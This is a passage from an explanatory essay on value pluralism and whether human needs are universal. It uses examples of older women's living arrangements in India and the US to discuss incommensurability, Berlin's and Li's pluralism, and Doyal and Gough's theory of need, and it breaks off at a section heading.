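# Value pluralism and differences in human needs between people and cultures

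## What the question asks

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which is a form of another or of a single underlying value. Its rival, value monism, holds that every value is either a form of one basic value or a means to it. Both are views about value itself. A further question is whether one account of human values could cover everybody. This is far from obvious, because individuals and cultures differ in what they value, what they seem to need and how they try to get it. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have all worked on this question, often meaning different things by "universal".

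Suppose two old women are both doing well. One is a widow who lives in her son's household with his wife and children. The other lives alone on a pension and has a circle of friends. One could say that they have different needs, the first for family under the same roof and the second for a home of her own. Or one could say that both need company and control over their own days, but the first cares more about company and the second more about control. Or perhaps they have the same needs and give them the same weight, and a son's household and a circle of friends are just two ways of getting company.

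These descriptions imply different outcomes if the first woman moves into a flat of her own, with a pension and friends nearby. If she needs to live with family, the move will seriously harm her. If she and the other woman differ only in the weights they give to independence and company, she has gained some independence but lost some company, which leaves her worse off by her own weighting. If they differ only in how they meet the same needs, she should in time be about as well off as before. In practice, the outcome can be hard to interpret. She may come to harm because she needs company and only her own family can provide it. It is hard to say whether that is a different need or the same need with fewer ways of meeting it, and the answer depends largely on how generally one describes the need.

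Both women have real counterparts in India. *Assemblages of Care and Personhood*, by the anthropologist Sarah Lamb (2020), describes Jethima, a 73-year-old former schoolteacher who lives in Kolkata with her son, his wife and their daughter. Jethima told Lamb that most mothers there still live with their sons and that most sons look after them. In a 2024 essay for American Ethnologist, Lamb wrote about Jayanti, who is 81 and has been a widow since her forties. Jayanti lives alone in Pune and does her own cooking and shopping, to the dismay of her neighbours. She tells friends who hope to depend on a son that they must live their own lives. Both women speak Bengali and come from educated families, so a contrast between Indian and Western culture is too coarse to explain why they live differently. Circumstances also matter. Jayanti's sons live in Canada and Australia. Malobika, a sales clerk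 nearing sixty who lives in a Kolkata hostel, told Lamb that she had neither children nor money, which rules out both a son's household and most old age homes. How a person lives is weak evidence of what she needs or values unless we know what else she could have chosen.

The contrast is large across whole populations. *Older people are more likely to live alone in the U.S.* (Pew Research Center, 2020) compared households in 130 countries and territories, using data from 2010 to 2018. In the United States, 27% of people aged 60 and over lived alone and 6% lived with extended family. Across all the countries, the figures were 16% and 38%, and in India about seven in ten lived with extended family. Not everyone is moving towards the American pattern, and some Americans are moving away from it. The share of American women over 65 who live alone fell from 38% in 1990 to 31% in 2023, according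 to *Fewer older Americans are living alone than in the past* (2025), a news report on a later Pew analysis.

### Values, needs, wants and satisfiers

A value is something worth having, doing or being for its own sake. Survey researchers use the word more loosely, for a broad goal that a person treats as a guide in life. A want is a desire, whether or not its object would do the person any good. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not she wants it. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of small children, who often do not want to eat what they need. A satisfier is a practice, institution, relationship or thing through which a person meets a need. If Jethima needs company, her son's household is a satisfier. When she talks wistfully of the days when the house was full and noisy, we cannot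 tell from her words alone whether she is voicing a want or a need that three relatives only partly meet.

People also use "need" in a sense that has little to do with harm. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) separates needs that serve a goal a person happens to have, such as a match to light a cigarette, from needs that protect a minimum quality of life, such as a toothbrush or a friend. Only the second kind has much moral weight, and it is the kind at issue between the two mothers. Colton also notes that a person can need something she already has, so Jethima still needs company even while her granddaughter is hanging on her shoulder.

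What counts as a need depends partly on how bad things must get before the harm is serious. Colton suggests that, in ordinary speech, people need whatever brings their lives closer to going well, which is a higher standard than a minimally decent life. If people need only what keeps them alive, everyone's list of needs is short and nearly the same. Under a higher standard, more things count as needs, so lists can differ more between people and cultures.

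The rest of this report also distinguishes between what people do value and what is worth valuing. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, called values universal if a great many people, in most places and at almost all times, in fact hold them in common. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls a value universal if all people have reason to value it. On Sen's reading, when Gandhi called non-violence a universal value, he meant that everybody had reason to value it, not that everybody already did. A good survey can settle whether a value is universal in Berlin's sense, but it cannot by itself settle whether one is universal in Sen's.

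Writers on ageing sometimes confuse what older people want with what is good for them. John Rowe and Robert Kahn, whose work shaped the American idea of "successful ageing", state as fact that older people want above all to be independent, and they treat independence as part of ageing well. Lamb replies that most Bengalis she knows would find the statement odd. This is a good reply to the claim about what older people want, but it leaves open whether they would do better to want something else, as Jayanti tells her friends they would.

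The philosopher Valerie Tiberius addresses the same gap in *Cultural differences and philosophical accounts of well-being* (2004). Some psychologists had concluded from cultural variation in well-being that no universal notion of it exists. Tiberius argues that the variation has only limited implications for what philosophers are trying to do, and she defends the search for a universal notion. This seems right, since people in two countries may thrive on different things for the same underlying reason. But the variation still matters, because a theory of well-being that fitted only the people who wrote it would be a poor candidate for a universal one.

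### Four claims in one question

Somebody who asks whether human values are universal could be asking about any of four claims:

1. One set of terms is enough to describe all people's values.
2. All people have the same needs.
3. All people give those needs the same weights.
4. All people meet those needs in the same ways.

People can understand each other's claims about needs without having the same needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on needs gives the hypothetical example of Bedouin who say they need camels, pita bread, good copies of the Koran and swords, and young New Yorkers who say they need internet access and mass transit. Each group could understand the other's list without much trouble. Taken at face value, though, the lists suggest that the groups share terms but not needs. Defenders of universal needs would say that camels and trains both serve a need to get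 about. They may be right, but they have to show this with more than the fact that each group understands the other's list.

The second can hold while the third fails. Suppose every old person needs both company and control over her own life. Jayanti asks why anyone should hand control of her life to somebody else. Amarnath Banerjee, a retired bank official of 70 whom Lamb and her research assistant also interviewed, calls the Western ideal of independent ageing selfish and puts cooperation first. Neither has to think the other's priority worthless. *Loneliness in Older Migrants* proposes, only as a hypothesis to test, that having no children may be harder for old people from cultures that put family and group first than for those from individualist ones. The hypothesis is a clear example of what a difference in weights would look like.

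The third claim can also be true when the fourth is false. For example, both mothers may care equally about company, but one finds it at her son's table and the other among friends. In *Human Scale Development*, Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn (1991) accept the second claim and deny the fourth. They hold that fundamental needs are the same in all cultures and periods, and that only the satisfiers, the means of meeting those needs, change.

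Of the four claims, the third and fourth both presuppose the second, since people must have the same needs to weigh them or meet them in the same way. But the second does not require all of the first. Two peoples could share every need while one prized a form of honour that the other had no word for. People can also meet their needs in the same way but weigh them differently. For example, two mothers may both live with their sons, one to be with her grandchildren and the other because she cannot pay rent. The sons may also have different reasons for the arrangement. *Living arrangements and property ownership among families in India* sets out two standard explanations of why children support ageing parents, which are that they care about them or that they are giving something in return for property the parents hand over or leave behind.

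Data on how old people fare have so far not shown which claims are true. *The mixed blessing of living together or close by* describes research on the effects of living with one's children as far from a consensus. Many studies, particularly in Asia, find that it goes with better mental health, while others find that it brings conflict. *Does living alone exacerbate depression in older adults?* reports, from Chinese national data, that old people living alone were less depressed than those living with their children. Even a settled result would be hard to interpret. *Unravelling the complexity of the relationship between social support sources and loneliness* treats loneliness as depending on what company a person expects, and cultures shape those expectations. A woman who always expected to live with her son may be lonely with the same number of visitors that would satisfy a woman who never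 expected to. The reason could be a different need, a different weight on family, or that friends are a poor substitute for her in particular, and a depression score is consistent with all three.

### What "irreducible" can mean

People who doubt that values are universal often say that some differences between people are irreducible. They may mean that nothing explains these differences, that no common terms describe them, or that better information and reasoning would not remove them. People can easily establish one of these claims and then argue as if they had established another.

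Social science can explain much of the difference between the two mothers, though some of the causes are still in dispute. The Pew Research Center links small households to prosperity, because people in richer countries have fewer children and live longer, and their governments may offer pensions or health care that let old people stay in their own homes. In India, old people rely largely on their families. Wealth probably doesn't explain everything, though. *Whose responsibility?*, a comparison of economically developed countries, cites a study in which only 3% of native Dutch respondents agreed that children should house their old parents. It reports that the norm appears to be significantly stronger in the United States, though differences of method make such comparisons difficult. Pew also found that 47% of Hindus aged 60 and over in Canada live with extended family, compared with 10%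 of all Canadians that age. The gap looks cultural, although many of these Hindus are immigrants or the children of immigrants, and money or pension rights may account for some of it.

It is harder to say whether common terms can describe the difference. Lamb writes in English, largely about people who speak Bengali, and a reader who has never been to India can follow why Jethima is content and why Jayanti is proud. But the words that come most readily also imply a judgement. Jayanti talks of living her own life, which Banerjee calls self-centred. They could agree on every fact about who cooks and who visits and still lack a word for Jayanti's way of life that both would accept as fair.

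More information might affect two of Lamb's interviewees differently. Jogesh Mondal, 71, has never been to America but has heard that parents there cast their children out at 18, and he concludes that such parents must learn to live alone. He might judge them differently if he learned that many American families don't do this. Samrat Ghosh, 80, has visited his two children in America and thinks Americans stay fit because they have to do everything for themselves. He knows more about the country than Mondal does, so if he still preferred the Indian arrangement, more facts would probably not change his mind. It is unclear whether more reflection would, and this would be hard to test.

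A difference can be irreducible in one of these senses and not in the others. Jethima's upbringing may fully explain why she wants to live with her son, but that gives her no reason to stop wanting it. Two people can describe their quarrel in exactly the same words and never resolve it. They can also disagree for reasons neither can trace, until one learns something and the difference goes away.

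Philosophers also use "pluralism" to describe values rather than people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes pluralists as those who think that values such as liberty and friendship do not reduce to each other or to one "supervalue". That could be true even if everybody agreed about everything. Monism, the view that there is only one basic value, could also be true even if people differed widely. If pleasure were the only basic value, Jethima might still find hers in a crowded flat and Jayanti hers in an empty one. So value pluralism and the claim that people differ need separate support.

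Still, the two ideas have a long shared history. In the 1770s the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder argued that each people has its own centre of happiness, and that an outsider has to feel his way into its life to understand it. Berlin admired Herder for this and drew partly on him for his own pluralism, which holds that there are many ultimate values and that they conflict without a common measure. Critics have often suspected both men of moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a culture or outlook. But pluralism does not entail relativism, because someone can hold that there are many values without holding that all value systems are equally true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses.

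Individuality, creation and disagreement are the hard cases for any universal account, because each seems to consist in departing from what people have in common. What is good for Jethima may depend on this son and this granddaughter, and a list of what old people need would not name them. Creation is hard to account for because nobody can list a value before someone has thought of it. Jayanti wears red, a colour that custom forbids to Bengali widows, and counts it as a battle won. Max-Neef and colleagues include Creation, Identity and Freedom among their nine universal needs, so on their account people may meet some shared needs by becoming different from one another. When Jayanti's neighbours tell her that a woman of 81 should not be out buying vegetables, they and she must share some idea of a good old age in order to disagree about it, but that shared idea does not settle who is right.

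## Many values without a common measure

Monists and pluralists can agree that having company and controlling one's own days are both good, but they disagree about why. A monist who thinks pleasure is the only basic value will say both are good because they are pleasant, while a pluralist can say each is good in its own right.

Almost everybody accepts that many different things are worth having, so a pluralist has to claim more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the stronger claim foundational pluralism. Heathwood's *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015) tests for it by asking what makes each good thing good. A hedonist may value both her morning coffee and the satisfaction of finishing a proof, but she says both are good because they are pleasures. Someone who thinks that pleasure and knowledge are both basic has two answers. The test also identifies theories that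 are monist only in name. "Well-being is the only value" sounds monist, but if "well-being" just means pleasure, health and achievement taken together, the theory has three basic values.

Some pluralists go further and deny that good things share a common goodness. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty were each good in themselves, but that both had the same property, goodness, in varying amounts. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this was preposterous. She argued that a good fountain pen and a good logic book are good in different ways, and that it makes no sense to call a book "just plain bad". Heathwood uses the name radical pluralism for the view that each basic good has its own kind of goodness. The view is appealing because if company and control were good in the same way, each would have some amount of the same goodness, and it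 would be odd if nobody could compare those amounts even in principle.

### Arguments for several basic values

The simplest argument for pluralism is by example. In 1930, W. D. Ross asked readers to imagine two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. If the first is better, pleasure cannot be the only good. He then held virtue fixed and varied the pleasure, to show that pleasure is good as well. A monist might answer that virtue leads so reliably to good things that people mistake it for something good in itself. Heathwood warns monists that this sort of explanation could discredit all our judgements about value, presumably including the judgement that pleasure is good.

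Monists also complain that a list of basic values is arbitrary. A pluralist who lists accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations has to explain why she chose those five, and if she points to a feature they all share, she turns the list into a form of monism. But a hedonist has to explain why only pleasure is on her list, and it is not clear that she has a better answer.

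Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams used regret to argue for pluralism. Suppose a day on the beach would be better for you than a day discussing philosophy, and you choose the beach. You have chosen correctly, but you might still reasonably regret the understanding you missed. Heathwood contrasts this with choosing a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one, where it would be senseless to regret the medium one. If every choice were between more and less of the same thing, it would always be senseless to regret the option you gave up after choosing correctly.

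Thomas Hurka replied that monists can explain regret too. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. You should give the ten, but then the first person gets nothing, and you can regret that even if pleasure is the only value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is not a moral loss, because on the monist's theory it does not matter morally whose pleasure it is. Heathwood's point seems more damaging to the pluralist. If the choice is between the pleasures of lying on the beach and the pleasures of discussing philosophy, regret is about as reasonable as before, and a hedonist can explain it by how unlike the pleasures are. Regret seems reasonable because the options differ in kind, which monists never denied, so it is weak evidence that there are several basic values.

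Other pluralists point to discontinuities, where some amount of one good outranks any amount of another. John Stuart Mill held that no quantity of bodily pleasure could outweigh the pleasures of the intellect. James Griffin wrote in 1986 that informed people rank a certain amount of life at a very high level above any amount at a very low level. If the higher and lower goods were amounts of the same thing, enough of the lower would presumably add up to more.

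The usual monist answer is diminishing marginal value. Suppose the first doughnut adds 5 units of value and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches 10 but never reaches it, so one symphony worth 12 is better than any number of doughnuts. The ranking has a discontinuity even though everything is on a single scale. Griffin anticipated this answer. He thought he might want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another even if the second never lost its appeal. The monist's arithmetic fails in that case. If each doughnut added a steady 0.1 units, 121 of them would be worth more than the symphony. The argument therefore depends on whether there are real cases in which the lower good keeps its full value and yet no amount of it is worth as much as the higher good. People may believe they have found such a case when they have only failed to imagine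 a very large number.

Monists who identify value with getting what one wants can reply instead that a person's desires simply have this structure. But people want things that are bad for them, so most such theories count only informed desires. Griffin saw that this requirement could undermine monism. Once desires have to be informed, the features of the things desired start to determine what is valuable, and the theory may again have several basic values.

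None of this refutes monism, which is the simpler theory. Patricia Marino argues that simplicity is no advantage if there are in fact several values. That is true, but it does not help us find out whether there are. The best evidence for pluralism is still the kind of example Ross used.

### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Two values are incommensurable when no common scale measures both. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that philosophers have used these words in several ways, and that some treat them as synonyms. But it helps to distinguish them, because incommensurability does not imply incomparability.

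It makes little sense to ask whether somebody got more enjoyment or more understanding from yesterday. Heathwood compares this to asking whether the earth's speed is greater than its size. Yet understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than one lick of a lollipop. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses such "nominal-notable comparisons" to show that options can be comparable even when they involve very different values. Williams also called it baseless to assume that people can weigh two considerations only by using a third. We weigh how a building will look against what it will cost without treating looks as a kind of money.

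The standard argument that some options are incomparable is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, just as adding a coin to one side of a balanced pair of scales tips them. But the improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one, so the original two were not equally good.

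We can score some lives for company and for control, and call one life better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

| Life | Company | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A+ | 3.1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

Option A offers more company than option B, but B offers more control, so neither is better. A third option, A+, is better than A because it offers slightly more company and the same control. But A+ is not better than B, which still offers more control. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. So A and B are not equally good, even though neither is better than the other.

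This shows that incomparability is a coherent idea, but not that lives are like this, because the rule for "better" guarantees the result. If we could add the scores, A and B would each total 4 and A+ would total 4.1, so A+ would be better than B. The rule is also too strict. A life that scored 100 for company and 1 for control would not count as better than one that scored 1 for company and 1.1 for control, although it has far more company and only slightly less control. Anyone who accepts Chang's point about the lollipop should reject such a rule.

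A less strict rule keeps the argument and avoids the absurdity. Company can have any weight from one third to two thirds, with control getting the rest, and one life is better than another only if its weighted total is higher at every weight in that range. The life with 100 units of company now easily counts as better. But when company gets a third of the weight, A scores 1.67 and B scores 2.33, and when company gets two thirds, the scores are reversed, so A and B are still unranked. A+ doesn't rank above B either, because it scores only 1.70 when company gets a third. On this view, the lives are incomparable because there is more than one reasonable way to weigh company against control.

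### Four readings of a hard choice

Raz accepted the argument's conclusion that careers in law and music were incomparable. He thought that reason permitted either career and that the person then simply chose. This seems fine for a choice between a banana and a pear, but less so for a serious moral choice, where picking without a reason to prefer one option looks arbitrary.

Another worry is that a series of choices that each look reasonable can leave someone worse off. Someone who has life A+ may swap it for B, since B is no worse, and then swap B for A, since A is no worse than B. She now has less company than she started with and no more control. John Broome replies that people are free to change their minds, even if they lose something by it, as long as they disown the earlier choice. He finds the swaps puzzling only if she endorses both at the same time. A person who kept switching between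 law and music would also miss much of what made either career worth having.

Raz also thought that some goods partly consist in a refusal to compare them with others. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that someone willing to put a price on companionship was not capable of having it. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That is a problem if incommensurability is supposed to be a fact about value itself, although Raz's account might describe well how marriage or friendship can differ between societies.

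Chang herself thinks the options in hard cases are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being "on a par". She calls options "incomparable" only when no positive relation of value holds between them. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She considers a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor, and Chang claims that a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

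Someone who believes in incomparability has no reason to grant the claim about small differences. Under the strict rule above, A is better than a life that scores 1 for company and 1 for control. If that life's control score rises to 1.1, A is no longer better. The gentler rule has the same kind of boundary, further along. For this reason, *Parity and Comparability* suggests that Chang's argument may beg the question.

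Broome thinks the hard cases are due to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle the matter. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the musical one. An incomparabilist says it is false that the legal career is better, false that the musical one is, and false that they are equally good. Broome says these three claims about the careers are neither true nor false. Suppose "better" means having the higher total on the correct weighting, but it is vague which weighting is correct. Every exact weighting then ranks A above B, ranks B above A, or ties them, but it is unsettled which of these results is correct. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

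Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose we gradually improve A until it is better than B, and the point at which it becomes better is vague. For some versions of A, it will be false that B is better but not quite false that A is better. By the principle, those versions are better than B, so the border is not vague after all. Since "better" clearly is vague, Broome rejects incomparability. But several philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on the argument and describes a formal model that allows both vagueness and incomparability.

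Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) give the most thorough defence of full comparability in *The case for comparability*. They argue that the logic of words like "better" and "taller" requires that, of any two things to which the word applies, one is at least as good or as tall as the other. Saying that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but that the soup is not better than the dessert, sounds like a contradiction. They think that denying comparability is the same sort of mistake, although comparability is a more controversial principle.

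Their account also bears on the strict rule for scoring lives. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a work of moral philosophy, may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining. If so, neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues say this phrase joins two comparisons with "and", so it is no exception to their principle. The strict rule also makes two comparisons, one of company and one of control, and we should not assume that "better" works that way. This seems right, but it does not apply to the gentler rule, which gives each life a single total and leaves only the weights in dispute.

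One set of arguments by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl relies on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Imagine a series of lives that begins with A and B, followed by a version of A with slightly lower scores, then a similar version of B, and so on down to lives that nobody would call good. Believers in incomparability would say that no life in the series is better than its neighbours. But the series begins with good lives and ends with bad ones, so somewhere a good life is next to one that is not good, and the principle implies that the good one is better. A believer in incomparability could reply that a life may fail to count as good because it falls short on some reasonable weightings, and that this does not make it worse than every good life. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) also reject these arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*. In a companion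 paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use comparability to reach other controversial conclusions, and they accept that some readers will take these as further reasons to doubt comparability.

It is hard to say which of the four readings is right, and the choice between A and B feels much the same on all of them. But if Raz is right, one person can prefer A and another B without either being mistaken. If one life is always definitely better than, worse than or equal to another, then unless A and B are exactly equal, at least one of these people is mistaken, though perhaps nobody could ever find out which.

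### Berlin's pluralism and the human horizon

Berlin was more interested in what people lose when they choose than in the logic of "better". *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, argues that we face choices between ends that are "equally ultimate", and that achieving some means sacrificing others. He thought it dangerous to believe that all good things must finally fit together, because people who believe this have often sacrificed the living for that harmony. *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) gives examples of conflicts between values: complete liberty for wolves is death to the lambs, strict justice can rule out mercy, and spontaneity does not go well with careful planning. Berlin concluded that a perfect life or society, in which nobody has to give up anything of value, is incoherent as well as out of reach.

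Ronald Dworkin denied that liberal values have to conflict. If we define liberty so that it never includes a right to oppress the weak, then preventing oppression takes no liberty from the oppressors. Li (2008), in *Cultural Configurations of Values*, answers that Dworkin needs to build limits into liberty because it would otherwise conflict with other values. Li seems to be right in most cases. For example, a woman who gives up a career to look after her parents has lost something, however we define "career".

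Berlin denied that any of this made him a relativist. He described relativism as the view that one person likes coffee, another likes champagne, and there is no more to say. He thought that many of the ends people live by are worth pursuing and that outsiders can see why, as modern readers can learn from Plato or the novels of medieval Japan. Amarnath Banerjee, who calls independent ageing selfish, and Jayanti, who lives alone and is proud of it, illustrate the difference. A relativist would say that Banerjee's judgement is true relative to his outlook and false relative to hers. A pluralist would say that company and independence are both worth having, for both of them, so Banerjee may be right about what Jayanti gives up but wrong if he thinks she gains nothing.

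Pluralism may still lead to something like relativism about overall verdicts. If company and control are real values but there are several reasonable ways to weigh them, "A is the better life" may be true only relative to a weighting. Some pluralists welcome this. Susan Wolf has argued that one kind of pluralism supports a moderate relativism, and Li describes his own position as partly universalist and partly relativist. But pluralism rules out relativism about the values themselves. It is a separate dispute whether disagreement between cultures supports that stronger relativism.

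Berlin needed a limit on what could count as a value, or else "many values" would mean "anything goes". He said that people pursue many ends, but not infinitely many, and that these ends must fall within the human horizon. An end is within the horizon if someone with enough imagination could understand how a human being might live by it. He thought that we can condemn another society's values but cannot pretend that they mean nothing to us.

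This probably doesn't exclude much. In *My Intellectual Path*, an essay from the end of his life, Berlin imagined people who worship trees only because they are made of wood, and not as symbols of fertility or for any mysterious power. He said he would not know what they meant. Their worship is outside the horizon, but nobody lives like that. The Nazis are a harder case, because Berlin did not think they were insane. He could understand how people who believed enough falsehoods, such as that some human beings are subhuman, might come to embrace Nazi values, which he found detestable. Those values were therefore intelligible, and something else must have been wrong with them.

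Berlin went further in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, saying that societies could scarcely survive without a minimum of shared values, and that few people today would defend slavery, ritual murder, the gas chambers or torture for pleasure or profit. But many slave societies survived for centuries, so a test of survival does not exclude slavery. It is true that few people would defend slavery now, but this is a fact about present opinion. The horizon sets some limit on what we can recognise as a human value, but to condemn slave societies Berlin needs a further premise, perhaps that slavery seriously harms the slaves whatever their masters believe. This would be a claim about what all human beings need, and he would have to defend it separately.

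### Cultures as configurations of values

Li applies pluralism to whole cultures. He holds that all societies share a set of primary values, such as knowledge, kindness, health, bravery, friendship, respect and liberty, and that some of these conflict. Each culture arranges them in what he calls a configuration, which is the order in which it ranks the values and how far apart it places them. For example, two cultures may both rank free speech above public decency, but one only slightly and the other by a wide margin.

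A lower-ranked value can sometimes outweigh a higher-ranked one. Li's example is the Confucian view that a duty to one's parents matters more than a duty to one's job. A reasonable Confucian will still go to an important work meeting if her parents only want company at the cinema, but she can skip it if they need to go to hospital. Li compares this to gold and silver. Gold is more precious, but a hundred ounces of silver are worth more than one ounce of gold. So a configuration works much like a set of weights, although Li says nobody can measure it precisely.

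On this account, the ancient Greeks valued benevolence even though they gave prominence to wisdom, courage, moderation and justice, and the Confucians valued justice even though they put benevolence, righteousness, propriety, wisdom and trustworthiness at the centre. Similarly, Li argues that Spanish admirers of bullfighting don't value cruelty, but see bravery, sportsmanship and tradition in it and think that these outweigh the bull's pain. This is plausible, but agreement is easy to find by this method, because nearly any practice expresses some value that everybody holds if we describe the value in general enough terms. Li admits that he treats the claim of shared values as a hypothesis, which would need evidence from surveys.

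Li warns reformers that a culture cannot raise one value without some loss to others. As a boy in north-east China, he met a man selling woven mats that were too short. The man shook a mat lengthwise to make it longer, and when Li's grandfather said it was now too narrow, he shook it the other way. Li thinks people who want to make Confucianism democratic often make the same mistake by overlooking what traditional Confucian values would lose. Part of this is just arithmetic, since giving one value a greater share of the total weight leaves less for the rest. The more interesting claim, that pursuing democracy would in fact damage something Confucians care about, depends on the details of the case.

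Li expects different configurations of values to last, because feeling, tradition, geography and historical accidents shape them along with reason, and because people usually can't tell in advance which values will serve them best. He describes a woman whose husband has become an abusive alcoholic. Most people would think it too early to leave after his first drunken insult, and too late after years of abuse. In between, people in a culture that stresses commitment will advise her to stay longer than people in one that stresses independence, and which advice turns out well depends partly on luck. This may explain why neither culture has driven the other out. It gives less support to the idea that both are right, since advice can be bad even when nobody can be sure how it will turn out.

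Li thinks some configurations are unacceptable. He says that extreme ones, such as Friedrich Nietzsche's, would neither help people survive nor last, and that traditions that have lasted must be meeting human needs reasonably well. This argument has the same problem as Berlin's minimum, because a tradition can last by meeting the needs of most of its members, or only of its powerful ones, at the expense of everyone else.

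Two cultures could differ in the way Li describes by giving company and control different weights, as in the earlier example. A culture that gave company two thirds of the weight would prefer life A, and one that gave control two thirds would prefer life B. Both would agree that A+ is better than A, and that a life with hardly any company or control is worse than A, B and A+. Li also allows for several configurations within one society, and Banerjee and Jayanti seem to be an example.

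Berlin's and Li's kind of pluralism denies only one of the four claims about universal values, namely that all people give the same weights to what they need. Berlin and Li deny it both as a description and as an ideal, since they think people can weigh things differently without anyone being mistaken. Value pluralism alone does not imply this, but it makes reasonable differences in weight easier to understand.

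Pluralism is compatible with the other three claims, and its defenders rely on some of them. Berlin's horizon requires that outsiders can understand one another's values, which is close to the claim that one set of terms can describe them all. Li assumes that all people have the same basic needs, because he thinks that values are responses to needs. He thinks people meet those needs in different ways, since some take their troubles to a priest and others to a psychiatrist. His main argument for shared needs is that human beings evolved as one species and could not have survived unless those needs were met. This is convincing for food and protection, but much less so for liberty or knowledge, since many people have survived with very little of either.

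## The argument that some needs are universal

Li's argument from evolution shows at most that people need what the species needed to survive. To show that everybody needs something beyond food and protection, one has to explain how people who survive without it are harmed, and to do so without relying on one culture's idea of a good life. Len Doyal, a philosopher, and Ian Gough, a social policy scholar, made an influential attempt to do this. They draw on the philosopher David Wiggins, whose *Claims of Need* (1985) explains how needs differ from wants.

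### What makes a need claim true

Whether a person needs something depends, in Wiggins's phrase, on "the way the world is", while whether she wants it depends on what she has in mind. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, gives the example of a diabetic, who needs insulin even if he has never heard of it. If the insulin is in a blue bottle that he thinks contains poison, he needs what is in the bottle but doesn't want it. How something is described can change whether he wants it, but not whether he needs it.

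A person or a whole culture can be wrong about what they need. Needs are therefore objective, but not necessarily universal. For example, people with type 1 diabetes need insulin injections, but most people don't.

Like Colton, Wiggins set apart needs that merely serve a goal a person happens to have. He thought "need" also has a second sense, in which the purpose of avoiding serious harm is part of the word's meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the needs that matter morally are those where going without would be very bad, little could change that, and hardly anything else could replace what is needed.

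Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, denies that "need" has a second sense. He thinks every need claim depends on a purpose, and that when a speaker doesn't state one, listeners assume survival or the avoidance of harm because they can't guess anything more specific. When planners say that a country needs more motorways, the claim is usually false on Wiggins's reading, since people could avoid serious harm without them. Brandon thinks the planners mean that people could not go on living much as they do now. That may be true, and we can then ask whether living that way is worth the drawbacks. He also worries that fixing the purpose encourages officials to narrow it to bare survival. Wiggins himself said that although no human being as such needs a retinue of a hundred knights, King Lear did after giving up his throne.

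It may not matter much who is right about the word. Anyone who claims that all people need the same things still has to answer Brandon's question of what people need them for. Doyal and Gough answer that people need health and autonomy to pursue any goal.

### From any goal to health and autonomy

Doyal and Gough (1991), in *A theory of human need*, defend universal needs against both cultural relativists and those who reduce needs to preferences. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

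1. People pursue different goals, depending on who they are and where they live.
2. To pursue any goal, a person has to take part in some form of social life.
3. To take part in any form of social life, a person must have physical health and autonomy.
4. So everybody needs physical health and autonomy, whatever she values.

Doyal and Gough define serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good", whatever that vision is. This differs from feeling bad, since a person can be anxious while pursuing her goals well, or content despite having lost the ability to pursue any.

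The third premise requires more than survival, because someone in a deep coma on life support survives but cannot pursue anything. It also requires more than physical health, because a person has to form aims, have beliefs about how to achieve them, and act on those beliefs. Doyal and Gough call this basic autonomy, "the ability to make informed choices about what should be done" and how to do it. They think it depends on mental health, on understanding one's culture and its expectations, and on opportunities to do the things that matter in every society, such as working or bringing up children.

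Critical autonomy is the capacity to compare the rules of different cultures, reflect on the rules of one's own culture, work with others to change them and, as a last resort, move to another culture. It requires the three conditions for basic autonomy and also some political freedom.

Doyal and Gough's four steps are about requirements, and do not imply that people are driven to seek health or autonomy. Gough rejects the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory of needs partly because it is a theory of motivation, and people often desire things that harm them. Drives and requirements are easy to confuse. Gasper (2007), in *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing*, recalls a workshop at which psychologists, economists, philosophers and others used the word "needs" for drives, for the requirements of some goal and for moral priorities, and switched between these meanings almost from one sentence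 to the next. To reach moral priorities, Doyal and Gough add the argument that a society cannot consistently impose duties on people without making sure they are able to carry them out.

### Testing the premises

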